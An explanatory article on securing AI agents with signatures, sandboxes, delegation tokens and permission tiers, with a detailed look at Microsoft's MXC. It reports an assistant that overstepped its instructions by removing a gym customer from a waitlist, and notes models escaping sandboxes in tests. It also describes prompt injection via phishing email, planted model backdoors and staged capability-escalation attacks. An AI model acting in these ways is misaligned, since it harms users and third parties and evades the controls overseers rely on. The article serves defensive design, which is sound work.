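# Permission tiers for AI agents based on verified identity and restricted execution environments

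## Agents, signatures, sandboxes and permission tiers

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, calling online services or operating other apps. A permission tier is a named set of permissions available to every agent that meets a stated condition. An operating system, a website or a company can base that condition on two older security tools, digital signatures and sandboxes. A digital signature identifies who released a piece of software, and a sandbox limits what the software can reach while it runs.

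Suppose a user installs an agent on her laptop to handle her work trips. It reads her mail to find the dates, edits an itinerary and an expenses spreadsheet, and books flights with a saved card. Before the agent's first action, the operating system has to determine what it may access. The agent is useless if it can access nothing, but if it can access everything the user can, one mistake can reach her tax returns, her colleagues' confidential mail and the full limit of the card.

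Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced Copilot Actions, an agent that organises files, sends email and books tickets by clicking, typing and scrolling through apps as a person would. For the preview, Microsoft left the agent off by default and gave it a separate account from the user's. That account could reach a few of the user's folders, such as Documents and Downloads, and anything open to every account on the machine. The agent needed the user's authorisation for anything else, and the user could share a folder with it just as they would with a family member who has a login on the same PC. Microsoft also required a trusted source to sign any agent that integrates with Windows, so that it could block bad ones later. *Preparing for what's next* (2025), which Microsoft published a month later, repeated the signing requirement.

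### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as one or more generative AI models plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the models tools to act with. In the travel case, the tools might be functions for searching mail, opening a file and paying for a ticket. The scaffolding sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and the scaffolding runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. The text of an email that the agent opens at one step therefore helps determine what it does next.

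A mail program reads the same emails, but its developer decided in advance that it would display them, file them or flag them as junk. A reviewer could read its code and list the operations it can perform (bugs aside), but couldn't use such a list to predict what the travel agent will do on a given day. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) adds that agents often use a model to generate new code for each request, so some of the code that runs did not exist when the vendor shipped the package.

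Users also give agents less precise instructions than they give ordinary programs. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that ordinary programs take structured input. A click on "Pay" is a clear record of what the user wanted, and an auditor can find it afterwards. An agent may instead get a forwarded email thread with the words "sort this out", or a scanned invoice and a voice message, and has to work out how much the user has authorised.

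How much new machinery this requires is debatable. Signing and sandboxing are among the oldest principles of computer security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the comments NIST received from industry and researchers. Commenters widely agreed that agents pose novel threats and that established security principles still apply, with some adaptation.

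### Making and checking a signature

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical relation between them. The signer, meaning the person or organisation whose private key produces the signature, keeps that key secret and publishes the other. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure for US federal agencies, and code signing, the practice of attaching signatures to software, follows the same pattern:

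1. The signer runs the package through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. A change to a single character of the package produces a different hash, and for the functions in current use nobody knows a practical way to construct a second package with the same one.
2. The signer applies the private key to the hash. The output is the signature.
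3. The signer distributes the package together with the signature and a certificate, a signed statement by an issuer that the public key belongs to a named party.
4. The user's operating system computes the hash of the package that actually arrived.
5. It tests the signature against this hash, using the signer's public key.
6. It follows the certificates from the signer's own up to one that it already trusts.

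Let *m* be the package, H the hash function, *sk* the private key and *pk* the public key. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). The operating system receives a package *m′*, which may differ from *m*, and accepts it only if Verify(*pk*, H(*m′*), *s*) is true. If anyone has altered the package on the way, H(*m′*) differs from H(*m*) and the test fails. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing*, a page from the early days of downloadable software, describes step 2 as encrypting the hash and step 5 as decrypting it. That description fits RSA, the best-known signature method. The NIST standard also approves two methods based on elliptic curves, in which the checker tests whether an equation holds between the signature, the hash and the public key, without decrypting anything.

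Step 6 is needed because step 5 only ties the package to a public key, and anyone can generate a key pair in a moment and label it with the name of a well-known airline. A certification authority, which usually issues the certificate, is supposed to check the applicant's identity before it vouches for the key. But the authority signs certificates with its own key, so the operating system must also establish that this key is trustworthy, using a certificate from a higher authority. This chain ends in a root certificate that was on the machine before the package arrived. Engineers call these stored certificates trust anchors, and Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, note that their trustworthiness depends on how the platform installs, stores and manages them. The platform owner, the company that controls the operating system or marketplace,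 normally maintains the list of trust anchors.

A certificate is valid only between its start and end dates, but an authority can revoke it early by adding it to a published revocation list. Revocation is the withdrawal of trust from a certificate or a piece of software before it would normally expire, and this is what Microsoft means by blocking a misbehaving agent.

An agent's package may hold many files, including scripts, settings and written instructions for the model. Device drivers also come as bundles of files, and Microsoft describes a way to sign them in which the publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a catalogue and signs the catalogue. The signature doesn't protect any file missing from the catalogue. The signer of an agent also need not be its author. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the developer, who writes the code, from the signer, who manages the keys and may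 be an independent party willing to vouch for the code's origin.

If all six steps succeed, the operating system has verified which named party's key signed the package and that nobody has changed the signed contents since. These checks do not show that the package is safe to run, and Microsoft says so explicitly in its old introduction.

### Sandboxes, permissions and tiers

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits the files, network addresses, devices and credentials a program can reach. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page loaded into the browser and that usually could not touch the user's files. For the travel agent, a sandbox might contain one folder of trip documents and connections to the mail server and three booking sites. If the model tries to open the folder of tax returns, the attempt fails. The operating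 system enforces the limit from outside the agent, so it does not depend on the model's judgement or the vendor's good faith. Sandboxes range from a restricted process on the user's own machine to a separate computer in a data centre.

A website that the agent visits cannot observe what is happening on the laptop, but it can request attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running and where. This evidence is usually rooted in the machine's hardware.

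A permission allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading files in the trips folder or sending mail as the user. Security engineers have long advised giving each program only the permissions its work requires, a principle called least privilege. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points to the Unix command sudo, which lets an ordinary user take on an administrator's powers for one task. The paper argues that agents need something similar for their tools and tasks, and reports that such fine-grained control is still uncommon.

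Tiers save the platform from deciding about every permission for every agent separately. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) offers a worked set of five for agents that write software. Each tier is an allowlist, a list of what is permitted with everything else refused:

| Tier | Intended work | Files | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | exploring and reviewing code | read and search | no |
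| Scribe | scanning, writing documentation | read; write only in declared folders | no |
| Operations | version control, testing, deployment | read, write, edit | yes |
| Specialist | coding and analysis | read, write, edit | yes |
| Orchestrator | coordinating the other agents | unrestricted | yes |

If someone configures an agent with a tool outside its tier, installation stops with an error and the agent never starts. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant with only two tiers. The assistant can use tools that stay inside its own workspace without asking, but it needs the user's consent each time it uses a tool that reaches anything outside.

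The coding scheme assigns tiers by job, and SemaClaw assigns them by how risky the tool is. Neither depends on who made the agent. A tier needs some condition for entry, and the signer's identity is only one option.

### The rule under examination

An agent gets broader access when its signer is better established, and it runs in an environment that limits everything else it can do.

Let T(*s*) be the set of permissions that the platform attaches to signer *s*, and let E be the set of operations that the sandbox makes possible. An agent from *s* may perform an action only if it is in both T(*s*) and E. If *s* is better established than *r*, then T(*s*) contains everything in T(*r*) and perhaps more. For example, an unsigned travel agent might get no permissions. One signed by an individual with a verified name might read the user's mail and draft an itinerary, and one signed by a large travel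 company might also pay for tickets up to some limit without asking. None of the three could open the password store, because opening it is not in E.

Under the requirement Microsoft announced in 2025, the signature determines whether an agent is admitted, and the user then decides what it may access. The rule under examination also lets the signature determine part of *how much* the agent may do. It does not define "better established", which could refer to a verified legal name, a long record without incidents or a contract with the platform owner. Each of these criteria would produce a different ranking.

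The main reason for such a rule is that asking the user every time soon stops working. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. If the platform has to allow some actions without asking, it needs a basis for choosing which. The signer's identity is available before the agent has done anything and takes almost no effort to check. Microsoft's old introduction to code signing gives another reason, which is that publishers are accountable for the programs they sign, and this deters people from distributing harmful code.

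Giving agents "broader access" may conflict with government security guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. If that is right, even the highest tier should be fairly narrow, and the signer's standing can only affect how much access an agent gets within that limit.

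### Five ways of doing harm

The rule's value depends on what it has to protect against. An agent can come to do harm in at least five ways, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

1. *A hostile author.* A fraudster obtains a certificate, then signs and publishes a travel agent that copies every mailbox it reads to his own server.
2. *An altered package.* An honest company releases a travel agent, and someone who controls a download site adds a password-stealing script to the copy there.
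3. *A compromised signer.* A thief steals the honest company's private key and uses it to sign a harmful update.
4. *An honest agent misled by what it reads.* A phishing email contains text telling the agent to download a piece of malware, and the agent does so.
5. *An agent that exceeds its instructions unprompted.* A user asks an assistant to get her into a full gym class, and it removes another customer from the waiting list.

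The third entry also covers supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts software or a build process the signer relies on, so the honest company signs the harmful code itself.

The phishing email is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It also makes the agent what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The gym case is real, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed it from an ABC News report in August. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved the removal, which the assistant could not undo.

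Key theft and the signing of malicious code are on the list because Cooper and colleagues identify them as threats to code signing in general; neither is specific to agents. Prompt injection and misbehaviour by a model that has not been tampered with come from NIST's request for information, which set out to cover the risks of putting a model inside software. NIST also names models with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. This is a case of a hostile author if the agent's own developer planted the backdoor, and a supply-chain attack if a supplier did so without the developer's knowledge.

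Of the five cases, the signature check directly catches only the altered package, because its hash no longer matches. With a hostile author or a stolen key, the signature is valid, and the platform can only try to find out and revoke. The platform has fewer options against a misled or overreaching agent, because the package may be exactly what an honest company meant to release, and there may be no bad signer or stolen key to revoke.

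## Whose identity is verified, and what a signature proves

A platform can withdraw trust only from something it has identified, and "verified agent" can refer to five identities. Suppose a small software firm developed an AI travel agent and a travel company operates it as a service. The agent acts for one user, as a process that started on her laptop this morning. The model that chooses its actions belongs to a third company and runs in that company's data centre. A platform that verifies only the developer, operator, user, process or model learns little about the other four.

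| Identity | In the travel example | Credential | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | the software firm | code-signing certificate | a certification authority or the platform owner |
| Operator | the travel company | signing key published at a web address | whoever controls that address |
| User | the traveller | a login, plus a delegation token for the agent | the service where she has an account; she signs the token herself |
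| Running instance | this morning's process | attestation, or a credential for that one process | the chip's maker, or whoever runs the machines |
| Model | the third company's model | a version name or a hash of the model | usually only the model's provider |

Published schemes distinguish different sets of identities. In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) distinguishes the running instance, the principal it acts for, and the implementation, which includes both the code and the model. According to South, when an agent acts for a user, a service must authenticate the agent's software and, separately, authenticate the user and record what she delegated.

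People usually let one application use their account at another service through a standard called OAuth, which identifies the registered application. Sharif objects that OAuth's logs and revocation apply only to the application, not to the individual agents running inside it. Sharif works for a security company and wrote the framework as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed the proposal.

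### A developer's certificate on an application

The software firm signs each release of the travel agent, and the user's laptop performs the six steps from the previous section before installing it. If all six steps succeed, the laptop has identified the developer.

The signature covers the files, so it is the same on every copy of the release and can't be used to distinguish this morning's process from a copy running on a stranger's machine. It also doesn't identify the travel company, the user or the model, which is never on the laptop. The booking site receives only web requests, not the package, and any program can label its requests as coming from the travel agent.

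### Signed web requests

Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent header, a line of text in which a program names itself. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that anyone can copy a User-Agent line, and that an address rented from a cloud provider is poor evidence of who is renting it. Under their protocol, part of an effort called Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its requests:

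1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent signs the name of the site it is contacting, the address of the key directory, and a creation and expiry time. It may sign more of the request.
3. It sends the request with three extra headers, which hold the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the directory's address.
4. The receiving site fetches the directory, or uses a recent copy, finds the key that the request names and tests the signature.

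The directory's web address serves as the identity, so the operator can change its keys without losing its record with the sites it visits. A site can log, limit or allow that address much as it now does with network addresses. If the directory is unreachable, the site should treat the request as unverified, not invalid. An unsigned request gives the site no information about the sender, not even whether it is a person or a program.

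According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. They leave the site to decide who operates the agent, whether it is benign and whether anyone authorised the request. The site needs further evidence to link the web address to a named travel company.

A signature that meets only the draft's minimum requirements covers the name of the site but not the page, the type of request or the contents. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. For example, someone could copy the signature from a timetable search and attach it to a booking. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a hash of the contents, which the draft leaves optional.

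Meunier (2025) presented early versions of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025, as an application of the IETF's existing HTTP Message Signatures specification. The proposal was then an individual draft with no formal standing, but the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has since adopted it. Meunier and Major, who work at Google and Cloudflare, posted a version on 1 September 2026. That version is an active working-group draft aimed at the standards track, but it is not yet a standard, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

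### Delegation tokens

The booking site may now be able to verify whose agent is calling, but not whether the user asked it to buy anything. Authorisation and delegation are outside the draft's scope. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, so nobody can later tell which of them made a purchase. He recommends explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what the user has permitted and remains identifiable as a separate party.

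In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose a token for this purpose. The token is a short document that names the agent, the service, the permitted operations, limits such as a budget, and an expiry date. The user signs it with her private key, and the service checks her signature and compares the agent's request with the limits. The service can also ask the agent to sign a random string, which someone who had copied the token but not the agent's key could not do.

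Their example is a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris. The user signs a token that gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of 5,000 dollars. Atlas issues a narrower token to a flight agent, Skyway, which may reserve tickets worth up to 1,500 dollars but may not pay for them. After the user approves the whole plan, Atlas withdraws the reservation tokens and issues new ones that permit payment of more precise amounts.

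Let D₀ be the set of operations that the user permits and Dₖ the set in the *k*-th token of the chain. The airline follows the chain back to the user and accepts the last token only if

Dₖ ⊆ Dₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ D₀.

Each agent can then pass on only authority that it has. Subramanian and Sengupta concede that what counts as a narrower grant depends on the domain. An airline can easily compare two budgets, but it may have more trouble with a condition such as "only if the meeting goes ahead". Each service also needs the user's public key in advance.

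A separate software module holds the private keys where the model cannot read them, so a malicious email cannot make the model reveal them. The email might still persuade the agent to spend its budget on the wrong hotel. The agent's token would be valid and the purchase within the token's limits, so the hotel would have no reason to refuse.

### What attestation adds for the running instance

One operator's key may sign requests from thousands of machines, and a site cannot tell from the signature what software any of them is running. Attestation provides evidence of what a machine is running. As a program loads, a protected part of the hardware hashes its code. The site sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the hash, using a key that the chip's maker has certified. The site compares the hash with that of the release it expects, and checks the random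 number to rule out a replay of an old response.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, regards hardware attestation as the strongest evidence that a declared program actually ran, but notes that most services selling online access to language models do not offer it. Hardware attestation also shifts the user's trust to the chip's maker. A weaker kind of attestation is already common in data centres, where systems using the SPIFFE standard give each running program a cryptographic identity. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that SPIFFE attests which machine or container is running. It does not cover the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

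Even an attested agent can acquire a new tool after it has started, and its code need not change when it does.

### Binding a certificate to a set of tools

Zhou calls this attack silent capability escalation. In his example, a company certifies a coding agent that can write code and run tests, and the agent later gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's program and key have not changed, so the certificate is still valid, even though the agent may now be able to send the company's code anywhere.

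His remedy is to put a hash of the tool list into the certificate. For each tool, the issuer records an identifier, a version and a hash of the source code. It arranges these records in a fixed format and hashes the whole list. Let S₀ be the list at certification, S(*t*) the list at time *t* and H the hash function. The agent gets access only while

H(S(*t*)) = H(S₀).

If the agent gains a browser, or if someone replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version, the agent's tools no longer match the list in its certificate. The agent then has no access until a person or organisation authorises the new list. Conversations and stored preferences are not on the list, so ordinary use does not cause a mismatch. The certificate also names the agent's model and limits how far the agent may delegate.

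The check is fast. On an Apple laptop, hashing a list of ten tools took about 5 microseconds and verifying the certificates about 97. Zhou also built a research assistant from five agents that made real calls to Claude, Anthropic's model, and staged seven attacks on it:

| Attack | What detected it |
|---|---|
| Agent uses a tool outside its list | certificate |
| Someone replaces a tool's code | certificate |
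| Agent runs a model other than the declared one | certificate |
| Agent delegates without a valid certificate chain | certificate |
| Agent delegates further than its limit | certificate |
| Someone alters the log | hashes that link the log's entries |
| Agent substitutes an attacker's output for the model's | rerunning the model on the recorded input |

Comparison systems that relied on OAuth or ordinary activity logs detected none of the attacks. In 90 runs without an attack, Zhou's system raised no false alarms, and it added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took about a minute.

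These results show that the check works as designed and adds almost no overhead. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because Zhou designed both the defence and the attacks, and each attack breaks a rule the system was built to enforce. He ran nine more attacks as automated unit tests, which he says test whether the algorithm is correct, not whether it resists real attackers.

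The binding also has gaps. For a closed-source tool, the issuer can hash only the public description, so the vendor can change the code behind it unnoticed. For a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the list shows that the agent has the tool but not which commands it will run. The check also depends on an honest report of the current list. A compromised agent that supplies its own list can submit the old one, so the check needs either a gateway outside the agent or attestation of the software that compiles the list.

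Updates are another difficulty. Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year. He suggests certificates that renew themselves and entries that accept a range of tool versions, but an entry that automatically accepts new versions will also accept a bad version.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the model provider replaces the travel agent's model overnight. Nothing on the laptop has changed, so the developer's signature, the signed web requests and the user's token all still verify. Yet the agent may now interpret "sort this out" differently. Ramil and colleagues argue that recording a hash of the model in an agent's credentials achieves little if nobody checks it while the agent runs, and they propose comparing the agent's behaviour with earlier measurements.

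Zhou tested one such comparison by giving each model the same prompt repeatedly, at the lowest randomness its settings allow, and measuring the share of character positions at which two answers agreed. Across nine models, average agreement between a model's own answers ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while answers from different models had an average agreement of 0.114. The comparison should therefore detect a replacement for Haiku but might miss one for Kimi. For prose, Zhou lowers the pass mark to 0.10, below the average for two different models, so a substitute could easily pass.

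Passing also leaves a margin. If a replacement passes on *n* randomly chosen prompts, then with confidence 1 − α it would fail on at most a share

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

of similar prompts. For 50 prompts and 99% confidence, ε is about 9%. Zhou planted backdoors in three open models, and reruns exposed at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration, because the tampering had also changed their ordinary answers. He leaves open whether a stealthier method would escape. The method also requires access to the original model, which a provider that has just replaced it may no longer offer.

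The same signed program can also run with different prompts. For example, one company might tell the agent to find the cheapest refundable fare and ask before paying, while another tells it to immediately buy whatever is available. The package and the tool list are identical, so the developer's signature and Zhou's hash are too. Zhou intends this, because he separates the tools, which determine what an agent can do, from the context, which determines what it chooses to do. A developer could include a standing prompt in the signed package, but nobody can sign in advance the emails that the agent will read next week, which also shape its choices. Separate credentials for the two running instances would at least let the booking site tell them apart in its logs.

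Sub-agents make it hard to count agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in small agents built on another company's model. Months later, investigators find that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, and by then the small agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out separate agents with stable goals of their own.

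A chain of delegation tokens can supply thin identity if every sub-agent presents a token and the services keep records, but it is less effective at limiting total spending. If Atlas gave five sub-agents 1,500 dollars each, every token would allow less than the user's 5,000-dollar grant, but together the sub-agents could spend 7,500. Somebody has to keep a running total, because checking each link of the chain does not produce one. Signed web requests do not solve this problem either. When a remote browser adds its signature to a request that an agent has already signed, the second signature records that the browser forwarded the request, but Meunier and Major warn that it does not show that the agent authorised the browser to act.

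A booking site may receive a correctly signed request from a company it has never heard of. The signature is as valid as a famous airline's, but the site has no record of how the company behaves. It can build one by recognising the same web address in later requests, though the company can switch to a new address whenever the record turns bad. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A certificate with a verified legal name would make the company easier to sue, but it still wouldn't show how the company behaves.

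In all four cases, a valid signature proves the origin and integrity of the signed bytes, provided that the private key is still secret. It does not prove that the agent is safe or competent. It also cannot establish what the agent is trying to do now, because the developer signed the release before the agent read its current inputs, such as today's email.

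## What a restricted execution environment enforces

The laptop can check each operation the travel agent attempts, whatever the agent decides after reading today's email. To open a file or connect to a website, a program has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call. The operating system can compare each request with a policy and refuse it, whether the request came from the developer's code, a misreading by the model or a phishing email.

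### The reference monitor

Security engineers call the component that makes this comparison the reference monitor. Every access must pass through it, the program it restricts must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to check that it works.

A rule in the agent's prompt, such as "never open the tax folder", can fail because the model may overlook it or instructions in an email may lead the model to ignore it. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a sandbox system for agents that Microsoft announced in June 2026, moves such rules out of the prompt. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, the developer lists what the agent may reach, the operating system enforces the list, and the agent cannot change it.

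The first condition is easy to break by accident. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's published notes on the system, gives an example from MXC's preview. Programs in the Linux sandbox were supposed to send their web traffic through a proxy, a relay that can block forbidden destinations, but nothing forced them to. By October 2026, a program that ignored the proxy could not reach any destination.

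The third condition is the hardest to meet. On an ordinary machine the reference monitor is part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a modern kernel is far too large for anyone to check completely. MXC adds more code, which has to translate each policy correctly into the kernel's controls. According to the same notes, a reader on the forum Hacker News counted about 350,000 lines in MXC's main programming language, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests.

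### Access lists and capabilities

A reference monitor needs a record of who may do what. One such record is an access list, which belongs to a resource and names the accounts that may use it. When the travel agent requests the itinerary, the monitor checks whether the agent's account is on the itinerary's list. The separate account that Microsoft gave Copilot Actions relies on such lists.

A capability is an unforgeable reference, held by a program, to one resource. It carries permission to use that resource, so the monitor that controls access doesn't need to check who is presenting it. Unix systems work partly this way. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a small number and keeps a private table of which file the number refers to and whether the program may write to it. The program can't get new access by making up a number, because the kernel looks up only that program's own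 table. But the program can pass an open file to a second program, which can then read it even if it doesn't have the right to open it.

The holder of a capability can also pass on a narrower one. Suppose the agent may read and write everything in the trips folder, and it wants a small script to add up the expenses. It asks the monitor for a new capability that covers only the expenses file, and only for reading, and gives the script nothing else. If a capability is a pair (*r*, *p*) of a resource and a set of permissions, the monitor will derive (*r′*, *p′*) from it only if

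*r′* lies within *r*, and *p′* ⊆ *p*.

The delegation tokens in the previous section follow the same rule, except that a digital signature, rather than the kernel's table, prevents forgery. With access lists, somebody would have to create an account for a script that runs for two seconds, then add that account to the file's list.

Capabilities also help with the confused deputy problem. A phishing email might ask the agent to attach `passwords.txt` to its reply. If the agent's account is on that file's access list, the monitor permits the request. In a capability system, the part of the agent that sends mail might hold references only to the files the user chose for this reply, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing the name of another file. This works only if the agent keeps its references separate. An agent that holds them all in one place is as easy to misuse as before. Access lists have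 the advantage that a file's owner can read the list to see who has access, whereas copies of a capability could be anywhere.

### Following one action through the controls

Suppose the user asks the agent to track a hotel's price. The agent writes a short Python script, which nobody has reviewed, to fetch the hotel's web page, find the price and add it to a spreadsheet.

Before the script runs, the agent's software needs a policy for it. MXC takes the policy as a structured text file. In an example from the project's public code page, Microsoft gives a Python script read-only access to the installed tools and write access to a temporary folder, blocks outbound connections and stops the script after 30 seconds. The hotel script also needs the spreadsheet and one website. It then meets four kinds of control:

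1. *Files.* The script opens Python's libraries and the spreadsheet. For each request the monitor checks the file's location and whether the script wants to read or write. It refuses a write to the libraries, where the script could otherwise plant code for other programs to run.
2. *Network.* The script tries to connect to the hotel's site. The monitor, or a proxy that the script cannot avoid, compares the destination with an allowlist. If the page redirects the script to another site, the new destination needs its own check.
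3. *Credentials.* The hotel may show its best price only to members who log in. The script has to use the password but has no reason to see it, so a separate component can hold the password and add it to requests for that one site.
4. *Devices and screen.* The script has no use for the camera, the clipboard or the display. MXC's policy covers the last two, and the monitor refuses any attempt to use them.

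MXC does not broker credentials, which is the third control, but it can force web traffic through a proxy on the same machine, according to *MXC (Windows)*, a guide from Varlock, which makes a tool for managing secrets. Varlock's tool supplies that proxy and gives the agent placeholders instead of the secrets.

The four controls apply regardless of who signed the agent, and Microsoft's separate signing requirement covers that question. The controls do not examine what the hotel's page says, so if the page contains a prompt injection, the script will still fetch it and the agent will read it. The same controls then apply to whatever the agent attempts next.

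The policy file looks much the same on every operating system, but the enforcement differs. In June, MXC on Windows could not yet filter connections by site or deny access to a particular folder. By October it could deny access to a folder, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. On a Mac, MXC still rejected rules that name a website, and its documentation advised developers to put the list of sites in a proxy. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's own sandbox tool supports such lists using the same Apple technology, so the limit seems to come from MXC rather than the Mac.

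### Stronger isolation and its costs

A sandbox can put more or less between the agent and the user's system:

| Form | What separates the agent from the user | What an escape requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | limits on one process in the user's session | a flaw in the kernel or in the limits | lowest; starts almost at once |
| Separate session | its own account, desktop and clipboard | the same | an extra session to run and manage |
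| Micro-virtual machine | its own small operating system | a flaw in the hypervisor | some memory and a short start-up delay |
| Remote machine | a different computer | a route back through the network or shared accounts | rent, network delay, administration |

Process isolation suits a coding agent that runs many short commands while a developer waits. Microsoft recommends a separate session for longer tasks that run while the user works, since an agent with its own desktop cannot read the user's clipboard or send false keystrokes to the user's windows. Both forms still depend on a kernel that the agent shares with everything else on the machine.

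A virtual machine removes that dependence by giving the agent its own kernel. A hypervisor, which is much smaller than the host's kernel and uses features of the processor, keeps the two kernels apart. A micro-virtual machine, or micro-VM, is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that, according to MXC's documentation, the agent's code starts in about 100 milliseconds and the micro-VM uses about 100 megabytes of memory. The fast start depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, so on Linux the machine boots from scratch every time.

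Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, compare four kinds of container for agents. They rate standard Docker containers, which share the host's kernel, low on security and count 37 published vulnerabilities in ten years, five of them scoring above 9 on the usual ten-point scale. They count one for containers with a user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, which is an ordinary program that answers most of the agent's system calls itself, so few reach the real kernel. These counts are a rough guide at best, because a product with more users also has more people looking for its flaws. Lu and colleagues also rate virtual machines high on security, and rate highest a kind that also prevents the hypervisor from accessing the agent's data. They say both of these kinds make it harder for an agent to work with the host machine and need high privileges to set up.

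Capable models have left sandboxes in tests, and Microsoft gave research on this ability as a reason for planning micro-VMs.

On a remote machine, the agent shares no hardware with the user. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents keeps pools of virtual PCs in the company's data centres. According to Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026), an agent checks out a PC for one task and returns it afterwards, and the customer pays for the use. A person can take over the screen to type a password and then hand control back. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes control of the agent, the damage stays within a disposable PC.

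Stronger isolation makes a policy harder to bypass, but the agent can still do whatever the policy allows. An agent on a remote PC that is logged in to the user's mailbox can delete all her mail, even though the PC is separate from her laptop. Similarly, a micro-VM does not protect a folder that the user has shared with it. A platform has to choose both its isolation and its policy, and stronger isolation does not make up for a careless policy.

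Teleport sells machines of this sort, and its *Secure Agent Environment* recommends hardware virtualisation and a fixed lifetime for every machine. It also explains why identity checks need a sandbox. An agent running unrestricted on a workstation can present any credentials it finds there, such as the user's saved database keys, instead of its own. The database would then check the user's identity rather than the agent's and detect no problem.

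### What Microsoft had shipped by October 2026

Microsoft's announcement in June mixed features that were nearly ready with plans. Its status four months later looked like this:

| Part of MXC | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process containers | early preview | generally available |
| Session containers | early preview, without an interactive desktop | generally available, with a desktop |
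| Linux containers on Windows | roadmap | generally available |
| Micro-VMs | roadmap | experimental |
| Central rules from a company's IT department | announced | still to come |

Microsoft warned on the project's code page that some of the policies the preview generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Programmers could still build on it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in July that GitHub's Copilot command-line tool was already using process isolation and that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, ran parts of its software inside MXC.

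General availability followed on 7 October. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Nvidia's OpenShell among the compatible tools, with support from Anthropic planned. The controls that separate an agent's activity from the employee's were not ready, nor were rules set through Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company PCs. Microsoft had also planned to apply MXC's policies to its remote PCs, but they are not among the four container types in Clubic's account of the release.

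*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that Microsoft removed the warning about security boundaries the day before the release, without changing any of the underlying sandboxes at that point. The notes therefore still treat MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not a barrier to a determined attacker. That seems sensible until someone independent has tested MXC, though the individual fixes since June are real.

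Writing the policy will be a harder problem for most companies. If it is too strict, the agent stops halfway through its work because it can't access one file. MXC therefore has three modes, which Clubic describes. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy does not allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records each refusal. Permissive mode lets those operations through, subject to the system's other protections, and records them so that a developer can see what the agent uses before tightening the rules. Permissive mode is useful for running a trusted program on test data, but it does not enforce the restriction that makes MXC a sandbox. Copying an agent's recorded behaviour into its policy is also risky. If a prompt injection misled the agent during the recording, the developer may approve the attacker's connection along with the legitimate ones.

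### The ClawLess rule

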